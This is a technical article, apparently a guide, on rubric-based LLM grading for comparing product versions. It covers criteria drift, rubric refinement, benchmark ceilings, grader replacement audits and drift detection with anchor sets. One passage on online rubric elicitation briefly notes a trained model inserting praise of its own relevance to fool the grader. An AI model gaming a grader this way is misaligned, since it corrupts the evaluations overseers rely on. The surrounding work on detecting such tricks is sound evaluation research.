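A criterion can separate two outputs only if one passes it and the other fails. If outputs pass independently with probability *p*, this happens in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is half of them when *p* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told the model that wrote their rubrics that, as a rule of thumb, answers should fail about half of the criteria. A middling pass rate isn't enough, though, because a criterion that both versions pass half the time at random only adds noise to the comparison.

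Criteria that every version passes are still useful. If every version so far has recorded the patient's allergies, the allergy criterion can't show which version is best, but it will catch a later version that leaves them out.

Rubrics also need revising because experts often don't know what they want until they see outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They watched nine developers build automatic checks for a program that listed the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. As they graded outputs, five of the nine wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another developer said of one criterion,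 "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several developers wanted to change earlier grades.

The study was small and used one simple task, but if its finding holds, a rubric written from version 1's outputs will mostly cover version 1's faults, and a new model may have different ones. Drift can also loosen a standard. After the change from "all" to "most", the same output with two proper nouns out of three passes instead of failing, so the score rises.

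### Criteria from comparisons of strong answers

*Chasing the Tail* presents a method for improving rubrics that can't separate good answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the question alone, and a grader uses it to score a pool of answers. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or sharpens criteria to capture the difference. The process repeats. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one met.

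Zhang and colleagues then tested how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's direct judgments of which answer in a pair was better. They used 1,000 prompts, with stronger answers from Qwen3-8B and weaker ones from its base model. The "great" answers in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, which drew on a wider set of models. The "good" answers came from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

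| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs of great, varied answers | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubric raised accuracy more on stronger answers (by up to 8.9 points) than on weaker ones. But even the best rubric was far less accurate on stronger answers than the original rubric was on weaker ones.

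The gain may also be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted ties as errors and didn't report how many there were. A criterion that breaks ties at random will get about half of them right, so if the tie rate fell by 18 points, random tie-breaking alone could produce a gain of about 9 points. Counting each tie as half correct, as paired AUROC does, would remove this problem.

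GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and supplied the preferences they had to predict. The researchers did this to keep differences between two judges from confounding the results, but the test therefore doesn't measure how well the rubrics predict experts' preferences. The test does avoid one weakness of Hyperscribe's acceptance rule, because the rubrics had to rank different answers from the Gemini answers GPT-4.1 used to refine the criteria.

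*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) applied the same idea while a model was training. For each question, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each pairing one from the current model with one from an earlier copy. It then added about eight criteria for differences the rubric had missed. This can catch tricks that nobody foresaw, such as including praise for the answer's own relevance to fool the grader.

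Training on human-written rubrics alone gave the model scores of 61.0 on general questions and 39.2 on science questions. Adding the extra criteria raised them to 63.2 and 41.5. These scores measure the trained model, so they don't show whether the new rubrics separate strong answers better. It's also unclear whether the extra criteria had to come from comparing answers. When o3-mini wrote them from single answers, the scores were almost as high, at 62.9 and 40.9, although the comparison method did much better on AlpacaEval.

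A product team could use this method to compare its old version with its new one, but the result could easily be circular. For example, if the new version gives more warnings, a model comparing the two might add a criterion that rewards warnings. The new version would then win whether or not the warnings are useful. To avoid this, experts should decide whether each difference is an improvement without knowing which version is newer, and the team should test the new criteria on fresh outputs.

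### Harder cases

A team can also give scores more room to rise by changing the test cases. OpenAI charted seven models' scores on the full HealthBench, a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, and HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
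| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

On Consensus, the scores are clearly bunched near the maximum, with all seven models within 8 points of each other. Two neighbouring pairs are also in a different order than on the full benchmark. On Hard, the models rank in the same order as on the full benchmark, and the gap between the top two nearly doubles, from 3.1 points to 5.9.

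However, Hard has only 1,000 cases, according to the news site The Decoder, compared with 5,000 in the full set. If scores vary as much from case to case in both sets, chance moves the average on Hard about 2.2 times as much, which cancels the benefit of the wider gap. Hard therefore separates the top models about as well as the full benchmark does, with a fifth as many cases to grade. It is worse at separating the weakest models, because GPT-4o's score can't go any lower.

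If a team builds its own hard subset from the cases on which its current version scored lowest, some of those low scores will be due to bad luck. An equally good new version would score higher on those cases, and the team would mistake this for an improvement. The team can remove this bias by choosing the cases with one set of the current version's outputs and scoring that version on another set.

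Harder questions don't guarantee a more sensitive rubric. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, leaves models plenty of room to improve. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that the benchmark overrepresents its hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians had the highest score, 59.0. When Farrow and colleagues added clinical errors to answers, Professional's rubrics detected about one in 30, while the original HealthBench's detected about one in five. A benchmark can be hard because models rarely meet its few criteria, even if those criteria don't cover most of the facts in an answer.

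### Rubrics fitted to each question

Broad criteria tend to produce ties because good and bad answers both satisfy them. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) confirmed this on HealthBench and looked for a cheap way to write specific criteria. For each question, their system finds the 20 most similar questions that already have physicians' rubrics and gives those rubrics to a small model, Qwen3-14B, as examples.

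With these examples, the rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rose from 0.426 to 0.545. That correlation was calculated across questions, so it may mostly reflect which questions are hard. The new rubrics were also better at telling good answers from bad ones, but the bad answers were easy to spot because a model had written them to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. So the study doesn't show whether the rubrics can separate two strong answers. Chen, Maiga and colleagues ran a harder test of rubrics based on searches of medical sources, and 62% of the near misses still tied with the original answers.

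The retrieved examples also made the rubrics more repetitive. For a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post, one criterion gave 10 points for stressing the need for transfer to a better-equipped facility, and another took away 10 for not stressing it. Whether a response stressed this would therefore change its score by 20 points, twice what the rubric's writer might have intended.

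RubricsTree, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built at Google Research, takes its criteria from a shared library instead. A panel of experts read 4,000 real questions to a personal health assistant and organised more than 100 yes-or-no criteria into a tree, from broad skills down to specific checks. For each question, a model follows the relevant branches and applies only their criteria.

To test it, the researchers damaged the assistant's instructions or the user's health data, then measured how often the resulting answer scored lower than one produced with both intact, which they call the detection rate. The table gives the range of this rate across four kinds of question for RubricsTree and for an existing grader that uses general principles.

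| Damage | RubricsTree | General principles |
|---|---|---|
| Missing instructions | 63–76% | 40–69% |
| Missing user data | 67–89% | 23–36% |
| Inappropriate instructions | 94–97% | 56–71% |
| Inaccurate user data | 97–100% | 49–58% |

RubricsTree did better than the older grader in all 16 comparisons. In 9 of them, the older grader gave the damaged answers a higher average score than the intact ones. But the study has no control for chance. If the researchers had scored two answers from the same intact set-up, a given one would have scored lower about half the time, unless they tied. A rate of 63% is therefore weak evidence of detection, while rates near 100% are convincing. False heart rates or glucose readings are also gross errors, and consecutive versions of a working product rarely differ that much. The test didn't include pairs of strong answers.

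RubricsTree's scores also agreed closely with those of six experts (kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the older grader). Only one of the six was an experienced physician.

### Do people write better rubrics than models?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested graders on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Each grader judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by human annotators who saw only the instruction, not the answers.

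| Grader | No rubric | Grader's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points for the seven graders tested, and by about 27 for most. With just two randomly chosen human criteria per question, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, well above any grader using its own rubric. Writing more criteria did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly when it generated 32 rubrics per question instead of 4.

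The models' rubrics often left out important criteria. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewarded a correct calculation, so the grader preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria.

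The 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose difficult ones, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. That is also why some graders scored below the 50% expected from guessing. But the result is still a good reason to test model-written rubrics, such as Hyperscribe's fixed o3 set, before treating them as equal to experts'.

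Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off near 85%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from pairs where the human preference was debatable. Graders also misapplied the rubrics. In one case, a grader noted that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway. In another, both answers met every criterion, so the grader made up an extra one about healthy hydration to choose between them. A team comparing strong versions will often have two answers that meet every criterion, and even a well-written rubric can't tell those apart.

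These results seem to conflict with criteria drift, since the annotators wrote good rubrics without seeing any answers. The likely explanation is that in many of the pairs, only one answer met a requirement that a careful reader could infer from the instruction. Two versions of a mature product will usually both meet such requirements and differ in ways that nobody listed in advance. To tell those versions apart, it seems better for experts to write criteria after comparing strong outputs, but none of these studies compared such rubrics with ones that experts wrote beforehand.

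### Faults that a rewrite can introduce

A rewrite can also make a rubric worse. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine ways rubrics fail, which they call RIFT. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Example in a rubric for medical notes |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The note reads well" |
| Ungrounded verification | Requires "the correct dose" without giving the dose |
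| Several requirements in one criterion | "Gives the dose and the follow-up date" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about allergies |
| Misalignment | Rewards a detail that has no bearing on the visit |
| Rigidity | Accepts only one wording of the diagnosis |
| Redundancy | Rewards a referral and separately penalises its absence |
| Hackability | Gives credit for the phrase "risks discussed" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Counts layout for more than the dose |

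The researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics and made 720 damaged copies, each with one of the first eight faults. They calculated 17 measures of each rubric's content, such as how relevant its criteria were to the task, and trained a simple classifier on how these measures changed between the original and the copy. It identified the fault in 75.0% of cases on the main test set. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was correct in 56.7% of cases and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Asking a model to review a rubric may therefore produce many false alarms. The classifier needs the original rubric for comparison, which a team rewriting its rubric already has.

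A team that rewrote its rubric to maximise the criteria's average relevance to the task would end up with fewer, vaguer criteria. Merging several criteria into one raised this measure, even though a merged criterion can't show which requirement an output failed.

Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5, playing five expert roles, judged which criteria were essential, so the human experts may have been right in some of these cases. The study didn't test whether repairing a fault helps a rubric separate strong outputs.

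New criteria can also be harder for the grader to apply. Rezaei and colleagues found that graders matched human verdicts less well on expert science rubrics than on general ones (average AUROC 0.768 versus 0.811). If a rewrite replaces simple checks with subtle clinical ones, the grader's Youden's J may fall and cancel some of the rewrite's benefit.

### How a rewrite breaks comparisons with earlier scores

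Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The old version of a system always passes six of them and passes each of the other four half the time, so it averages 80%. The team removes the six easy criteria because they no longer tell versions apart. It then releases a new version that passes each of the remaining four 65% of the time.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 50% |
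| New version | 86% | 65% |

The new version is better than the old one under either rubric, but it seems 15 points worse in the team's records, which list 80% for the old version and 65% for the new one.

The example also shows that removing passed criteria doesn't make a rubric more sensitive. If these criteria carry a share *k* of the total weight, then

new score = (old score − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

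With *k* at 0.6, removing the easy criteria widens the gap between the versions from 6 points to 15, but it increases random variation by the same factor of 2.5. The same pairs of outputs tie, the rest stay in the same order, and the team needs as many cases as before to detect the difference. However, removing the easy criteria reduces noise if the grader sometimes fails good outputs on them by mistake, and it changes how much each case counts if *k* differs between cases. Otherwise, only new criteria that capture real differences between strong outputs make a rubric more sensitive.

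Adding criteria can also change the scale by reducing the weight of existing ones. RubricsTree divides each branch's weight equally among the criteria below it. If a branch carries half the total weight and has two criteria, each counts for 25%. If an expert adds a third criterion, each counts for about 17%, so the original two lose a third of their weight even though nobody edited them.

The most reliable remedy is to save the old version's outputs and score them again under the new rubric. In the example, this would replace the 80% with 50% and show the improvement. At Hyperscribe's prices, regrading one version would cost only about $1,400 and take no clinician time. Saving the outputs is safer than planning to regenerate them, because a vendor may withdraw the model that produced them.

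Rescoring can be unfair to the old version if experts wrote the new criteria after reading its mistakes. The old outputs are certain to fail those criteria, while a new version with just as many mistakes will score higher if its mistakes are different. Hyperscribe's team generated ten notes per case for each version, so it could write criteria from five and rescore the other five. The old version would still lose points for mistakes it makes repeatedly, but not for one-off mistakes in the notes the experts read.

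As another safeguard, the team can grade one release with both the old and new rubrics. If the same version scores higher on both, the team can switch to the new rubric with more confidence. If the results differ, experts should compare some of the outputs without knowing which version produced them. Even a rewrite that passes validation can change which outputs a grader scores higher on other tasks, so this comparison of the rubrics should include every kind of case the product handles.

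A team can't use the overlap to calculate a fixed correction for older scores. In the example, the new rubric lowers the old version's score by 30 points but the new version's by only 21. Adding 30 points to every new score would turn the new version's 65% into 95%, but that version scored 86% under the old rubric. The formula above converts the scores correctly, but only because the team's one change was to remove criteria that every output passed. If a rewrite also adds criteria, the team has to rescore the outputs instead of converting their scores.

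To compare versions across several rewrites, the team can keep a core of criteria the same in every rubric and report its score separately. Rezaei and colleagues did something similar when they kept adding criteria during training but tracked progress on a fixed set of questions and human-written rubrics that contained none of the additions. The core should include criteria that every version passes, so that it can catch regressions. If the grader normally reads the whole rubric at once, the core should also have its own prompt, because new criteria in the same prompt could change the verdicts on old ones. Scores on the core will eventually reach a ceiling too, and the team can replace a few of its criteria at a time so that each core shares most of its criteria with the one before.

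## What happens to comparisons when the grader model is replaced?

Hyperscribe's team used one grader for all seven versions. A company that keeps releasing versions can't do this forever, because vendors retire old models and sometimes update current ones without notice. A new grader changes the scale, just as a rewritten rubric does, so a team can't directly compare scores from before and after the change.

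Suppose the old grader gave version 7 an average of 84%, and the new grader gives version 7's stored outputs an average of 75% and version 8 an average of 80%. Version 8 is 5 points ahead when the new grader scores both, but it would look 4 points worse if its score were compared with the old grader's score for version 7.

### How far scores move when the outputs stay the same

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They used the exam's official five-part rubric, which gives a total from 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairs of a model and its successor.

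| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and their direction varied even within the Sonnet line. Correlation with human scores was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, so a school that checked only the correlation would have thought the newer model slightly better. After switching, it would have recorded a 133-point fall in its students' writing scores, though the writing had not changed. A team can't always keep its old grader. In this study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 before Sunkavalli could use it on a second set of essays.

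A team can correct an average score with a fairly small anchor set of fixed outputs with fixed human scores. In simulations, using 100 anchor essays marked by both Sonnet versions on average removed the false 133-point fall, and the remaining error was within 13 points 95% of the time. The correction did much less for individual essays, where the typical error across the twelve graders fell only from 191 points to 160.

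The right correction can also depend on how good the outputs are. On two of four sets of English essays, all eleven graders were relatively harsher on better essays, while on another set the pattern reversed. A correction measured on an old version's outputs could therefore be wrong for a new version whose outputs are better.

Replacing the grader doesn't always change how systems rank. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family scored AI agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them identically. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 4.6 regraded the stored answers of nine models and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of verdicts. Some of those tests ask for a letter or a true-or-false answer, so the grader has little to interpret. But when Han and Kim's graders compared open-ended chatbot answers, they produced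 quite different rankings.

A newer grader isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four sets of human judgments and found no reliable gain in accuracy from any release to the next. Graders with similar accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable, because they can be wrong on different items. If each of two graders is wrong on 15% of yes/no verdicts, they could disagree on as many as 30%.

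### Three kinds of failure

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) is the most detailed study of grader replacement. The researchers used 348 machine-learning research proposals, derived from conference submissions, with human reviewers' ratings and lists of confirmed flaws. Three pairs of open models scored the proposals: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. These models are downloadable, so the researchers could fix the exact files, which a team using a vendor's service can't do. They also preregistered their prompts, analysis code and main tests before collecting each stage's scores.

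They describe a grader with a simple formula:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* is the grader's assessment of a proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight the grader gives each criterion, *b* is a constant, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new grader model can differ in any of these.

If only *b* changes, every proposal's total rises or falls by the same amount and the order stays the same, so the team can work out a conversion from old scores to new ones.

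If the new grader weights the criteria differently, the order of the outputs changes, and no formula can convert the old overall scores into new ones. Suppose one proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 4 and 8. A grader that weights the two criteria equally gives both proposals a 6. If the new grader gives soundness three quarters of the weight, the proposals score 7 and 5, and no formula can produce both scores from the same 6. The team has to rescore the old outputs with the new grader.

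If *g* becomes nearly flat, the grader gives almost everything the same score. Neither conversion nor rescoring will fix this, so the team should not use that grader.

In the table, separation is the gap between the average scores of 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals, divided by the typical spread within each group. The other columns use 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Replacement | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Separation, old to new | Tau between old and new scores | Tied pairs |
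|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 86% |

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. Two of the three newer graders were more lenient. The third, Gemma, was slightly stricter, but the difference could have been due to chance.

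They classify Qwen's change mainly as a moved scale. A conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average gap. One fitted to 24 of the specially selected anchors overshot, leaving a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. A team should therefore fit its conversion to outputs like the ones it will grade.

Even the better conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual Qwen scores moved. Most of that variation was probably noise, because when the researchers scored everything again, the changes for individual proposals had a correlation of only 0.25 with the original changes. Likewise, replacing Qwen 3.5 changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, but rerunning either Qwen version changed 24% to 29%.

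Gemma's average score hardly changed between versions, but Gemma 4 scored the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the third they rated highest 0.43 higher. These changes were reproducible (a correlation of 0.81). They also seem to be an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. Such a grader is probably worth adopting, but a team can't compare its scores with those from the old grader.

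All these differences may arise because the newer models know more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions barely narrowed, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The facts came from a model and excluded any evaluation by design, so expert notes might have narrowed the gap more.

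### A grader that explains itself well and scores everything the same

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. That is enough to explain the tie rate, because two random proposals will both have that score about 86% of the time (0.93²).

A team that spot-checked the model's written reasons would have found them convincing, since they were specific to each proposal and shared few phrases. When the researchers asked the model only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the clean ones, which its predecessor did not. So it could apparently recognise at least some of the differences in quality, but these rarely affected its scores.

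The failure depended on the prompt's wording and on the task, but changing the model's randomness setting made little difference. Rephrasing the same rubric reduced the share of identical scores on the anchors from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, and raised separation to between 0.92 and 1.64. On 48 short programs, half of them with a deliberate bug, the same model gave its most common score only 31% of the time and separated good code from bad nearly as well as its predecessor. It seems sensible to stop using such a grader on the task where it failed, but to try a reworded prompt before abandoning it.

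Replacing the grader probably changed the rankings less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Zhang and Yang write that the replacement changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but an appendix gives a range of 34% to 52% for the three replacements. With so many identical scores, the top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties. Mistral Small 3.1 was also a poor grader to begin with. The tau between its scores on two runs was only 0.34, so some of the reordering would have happened without a replacement.

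### Checking a new grader before using it

The researchers used these results to develop an audit that takes about 200 grading calls. Both graders score a small anchor set that includes clean, flawed and ordinary examples, and the team then makes three checks in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new grader lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use it |
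| Has the order changed? | Tau between the two graders is lower than each grader's tau with itself on a rerun | Rescore, or keep the old grader |
| Has the scale moved? | More than 10% of pass/fail decisions change | Recalibrate on the anchors |

Counting identical scores is the more reliable of the two tests for lost resolution. When the researchers resampled the anchors, Mistral's separation fell below 0.30 only about half the time. They estimate that 24 anchors are enough for a healthy grader if the set is deliberately chosen to include both clean and flawed examples.

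The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing data from the first three replacements, so they tested them on two more pairs of graders. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, with good separation, and 12.5% of pass/fail decisions changed. The audit recommended recalibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of decisions changed, which recalibration reduced to 19%. In the second pair, DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42 standard deviations, and the audit again recommended recalibration. The researchers didn't check that result on more proposals.

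These tests support the audit less than they seem to, because they applied only the first and third checks. For the GPT pair, tau between the graders on the anchors was 0.85, lower than each grader's tau with itself (0.89 for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for GPT-5.5), so the second check would have led to rescoring. Rescoring may have been better, since nearly a fifth of decisions still differed after recalibration. The second check would also have led to rescoring for all three original pairs, including Qwen, because it makes no allowance for small differences. Neither later test involved a grader that had lost resolution, so the rule for rejecting a grader has not been independently tested.

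For a team comparing versions of a product, rescoring the old outputs with the new grader is usually safer than recalibrating. It works whether the scale or the order of the scores has changed, and it is cheap at Hyperscribe's prices. Recalibration is most useful when the team no longer has the old outputs.

Switching to another company's model is likely to disrupt comparisons more than moving to a successor would. When Zhang and Yang compared their six models across families, the median tau was 0.30, and each switch replaced 40% to 77% of the top 30%.

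### Did the system change, or the grader?

A team can plan for a grader replacement it knows about. But if a vendor updates the grader without notice, or a colleague edits the grading prompt, the team sees only that scores have fallen and might withdraw a good version of its product.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the product or the grader. Before monitoring starts, the team collects human-scored outputs to serve as anchors. The current grader then rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Product changes can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move beyond ordinary noise, the grader must have changed.

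It is hard to tell when the scores have moved enough to indicate a real change. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm carries that risk each time the team runs it. A team that tests after every new score runs it hundreds of times, so the overall risk is much higher. Li ran such a test on simulated streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

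Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has become harsher. The stake starts at 1, and after *n* anchor scores it equals the product of

1 + λᵢ(*q* − *g*ᵢ)

over all *n* scores. Here *g*ᵢ is the difference between the grader's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *q* is the average of that difference before monitoring began, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier scores. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, looks for a grader that has become more lenient.

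If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often the team looks. If the grader has become harsher, the stake tends to multiply. For example, if it grew by 5% per anchor, it would pass 100 after 95 anchors. The main experiment rated answers on five qualities, which makes ten series of bets, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%. The observed false-alarm rate was 3%.

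A separate monitor raises an alarm when scores on the product's new outputs fall. The rule for assigning blame compares the two alarms:

- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of outputs after the product alarm, the rule blames the grader.
- If the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that period, the rule blames the product.
- If neither alarm sounds, the rule reports no change.

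The waiting period is necessary because a harsher grader also lowers the product's scores, and the product alarm may sound first.

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300. The set-up rescored one of 200 anchors after every five outputs. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. The rule detected the change in 60 of 60 runs and never attributed it to the product, but it typically needed about 500 outputs to detect it. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

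The new grader was more lenient, however, and the product monitor detects only falling scores, so the rule was very unlikely to attribute this change to the product. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the rule attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other ten. On the summaries, it attributed the change to the grader in all 120 runs.

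In half of those runs, the product had really got worse at the same time. The rule is designed to attribute such cases to the grader, on the grounds that the product's scores can't be trusted until the team has dealt with the grader. The product may therefore have got worse even when the rule identifies the grader as the cause. When only the product got worse, the method correctly identified it as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and missed the change in 17.

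Too few anchors can make the verdict misleading. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 outputs, the method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li made the grader artificially harsher under the same conditions, the product alarm usually sounded long before the anchor alarm. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

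### When the grader stays the same but the outputs change

Fixed anchors can show that a grader has changed, but not that an unchanged grader is less accurate on newer outputs. If a new version's outputs are written in a way that the grader often misjudges, the grader's error rate will differ between versions, but the anchor scores will not change because the anchors contain none of that writing.

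When Singh and colleagues retrained their graders on newer models' answers, the graders became more accurate on those answers, but their accuracy on older ones changed little. An anchor set of older answers would have missed most of that gain. To cover new outputs, a team needs to add human-scored examples from each new version. It should report results on the original anchors separately so that it can still tell whether the grader has changed.

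Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied what happens when the grader model stays the same and the material it grades changes. They used conversations with online-shopping chatbots that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each stream of 500 chatbot turns, the mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly after the 214th.

The published figures imply that when GPT-5.4 nano graded with its original prompt, its average error after the change rose from about 0.5 points to about 0.75 in one type of stream and fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 in another. The same model with the same prompt can therefore become more or less accurate depending only on what it grades.

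The study's main purpose was to test automatic repairs to the grading prompt. At set points in the stream, a program used recent human ratings to rewrite the rubric or other instructions, or to add examples. This often worked well until the material changed. The table shows one of the worst cases, in which a stronger model, GPT-5.4, repeatedly rewrote the rubric for GPT-5.4 nano. The figures are medians of three runs.

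| Part of the stream | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.36 | 55% lower |
| Just after the change | 1.10 | 78% higher |
| After the next repair | 1.33 | 106% higher |
| After the final repair | 0.44 | 36% lower |

The repaired rubric apparently fit the earlier material too closely, and the first repair after the change did not help. By the end, all twelve combinations of grader and repair method again did better than the original prompt, though most by a smaller margin than before the change. Adding examples to the prompt sometimes gave steadier results than rewriting the rubric. In a smaller test, repairing at set points gave an overall error of 0.53, while repairing whenever recent errors grew too large gave 0.47.

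These results come from one dataset and assume an immediate human rating for every turn. A team with that many ratings would have little need for an LLM grader. With fewer ratings, repairs would probably be slower and less reliable.

When comparing versions, repairing the grader's prompt amounts to replacing the grader. Kleinkop and colleagues allowed up to six repairs in 500 turns, so scores from the beginning and end of a stream could come from quite different rubrics. A repair based on version 3's outputs could also make the grader less accurate on version 4's, as happened when the chatbot material changed. It is safer to keep the prompt fixed while comparing two versions and make any repair afterwards. The team can then test the repaired prompt on human-scored outputs from both versions and, if it is more accurate than the old prompt on each, use it to rescore both versions.

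## How can a team find out that its grader no longer tells versions apart?

When several versions in a row get nearly the same score, either they are about equally good or the grader can't tell them apart. The similar scores don't show which, so the team needs other evidence. Five checks can provide it, from one that uses scores the team already has to one that needs live users.

### Look beyond the median

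For each version, the team should report how widely the scores spread, what share of outputs get the top score, how often the old and new versions tie on the same case, and how often outputs pass each criterion. The team can compute all of this from stored results with almost no extra work. More ties and more top scores are early signs that the rubric will soon be unable to register further improvement.

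The pass rates show which criteria still do any work. Test designers call this item discrimination, meaning how well one question separates strong candidates from weak ones. It differs from difficulty. As *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a study of an educational dataset, points out, a problem that nearly every student gets wrong discriminates poorly. A standard model in test theory gives the probability that a system passes a criterion as

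*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the criterion's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. The criterion's information, which measures how precisely it helps to locate a system's ability, is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With the same *a*, a criterion that a system passes 95% of the time carries about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. A criterion that every system always passes carries none.

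However, a question that systems nearly always answer correctly can still separate some of them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts how many pairs of systems a question separates in a test of twelve. If all twelve answer correctly, the question separates none of the 66 pairs, but if only eleven do, it separates 11.

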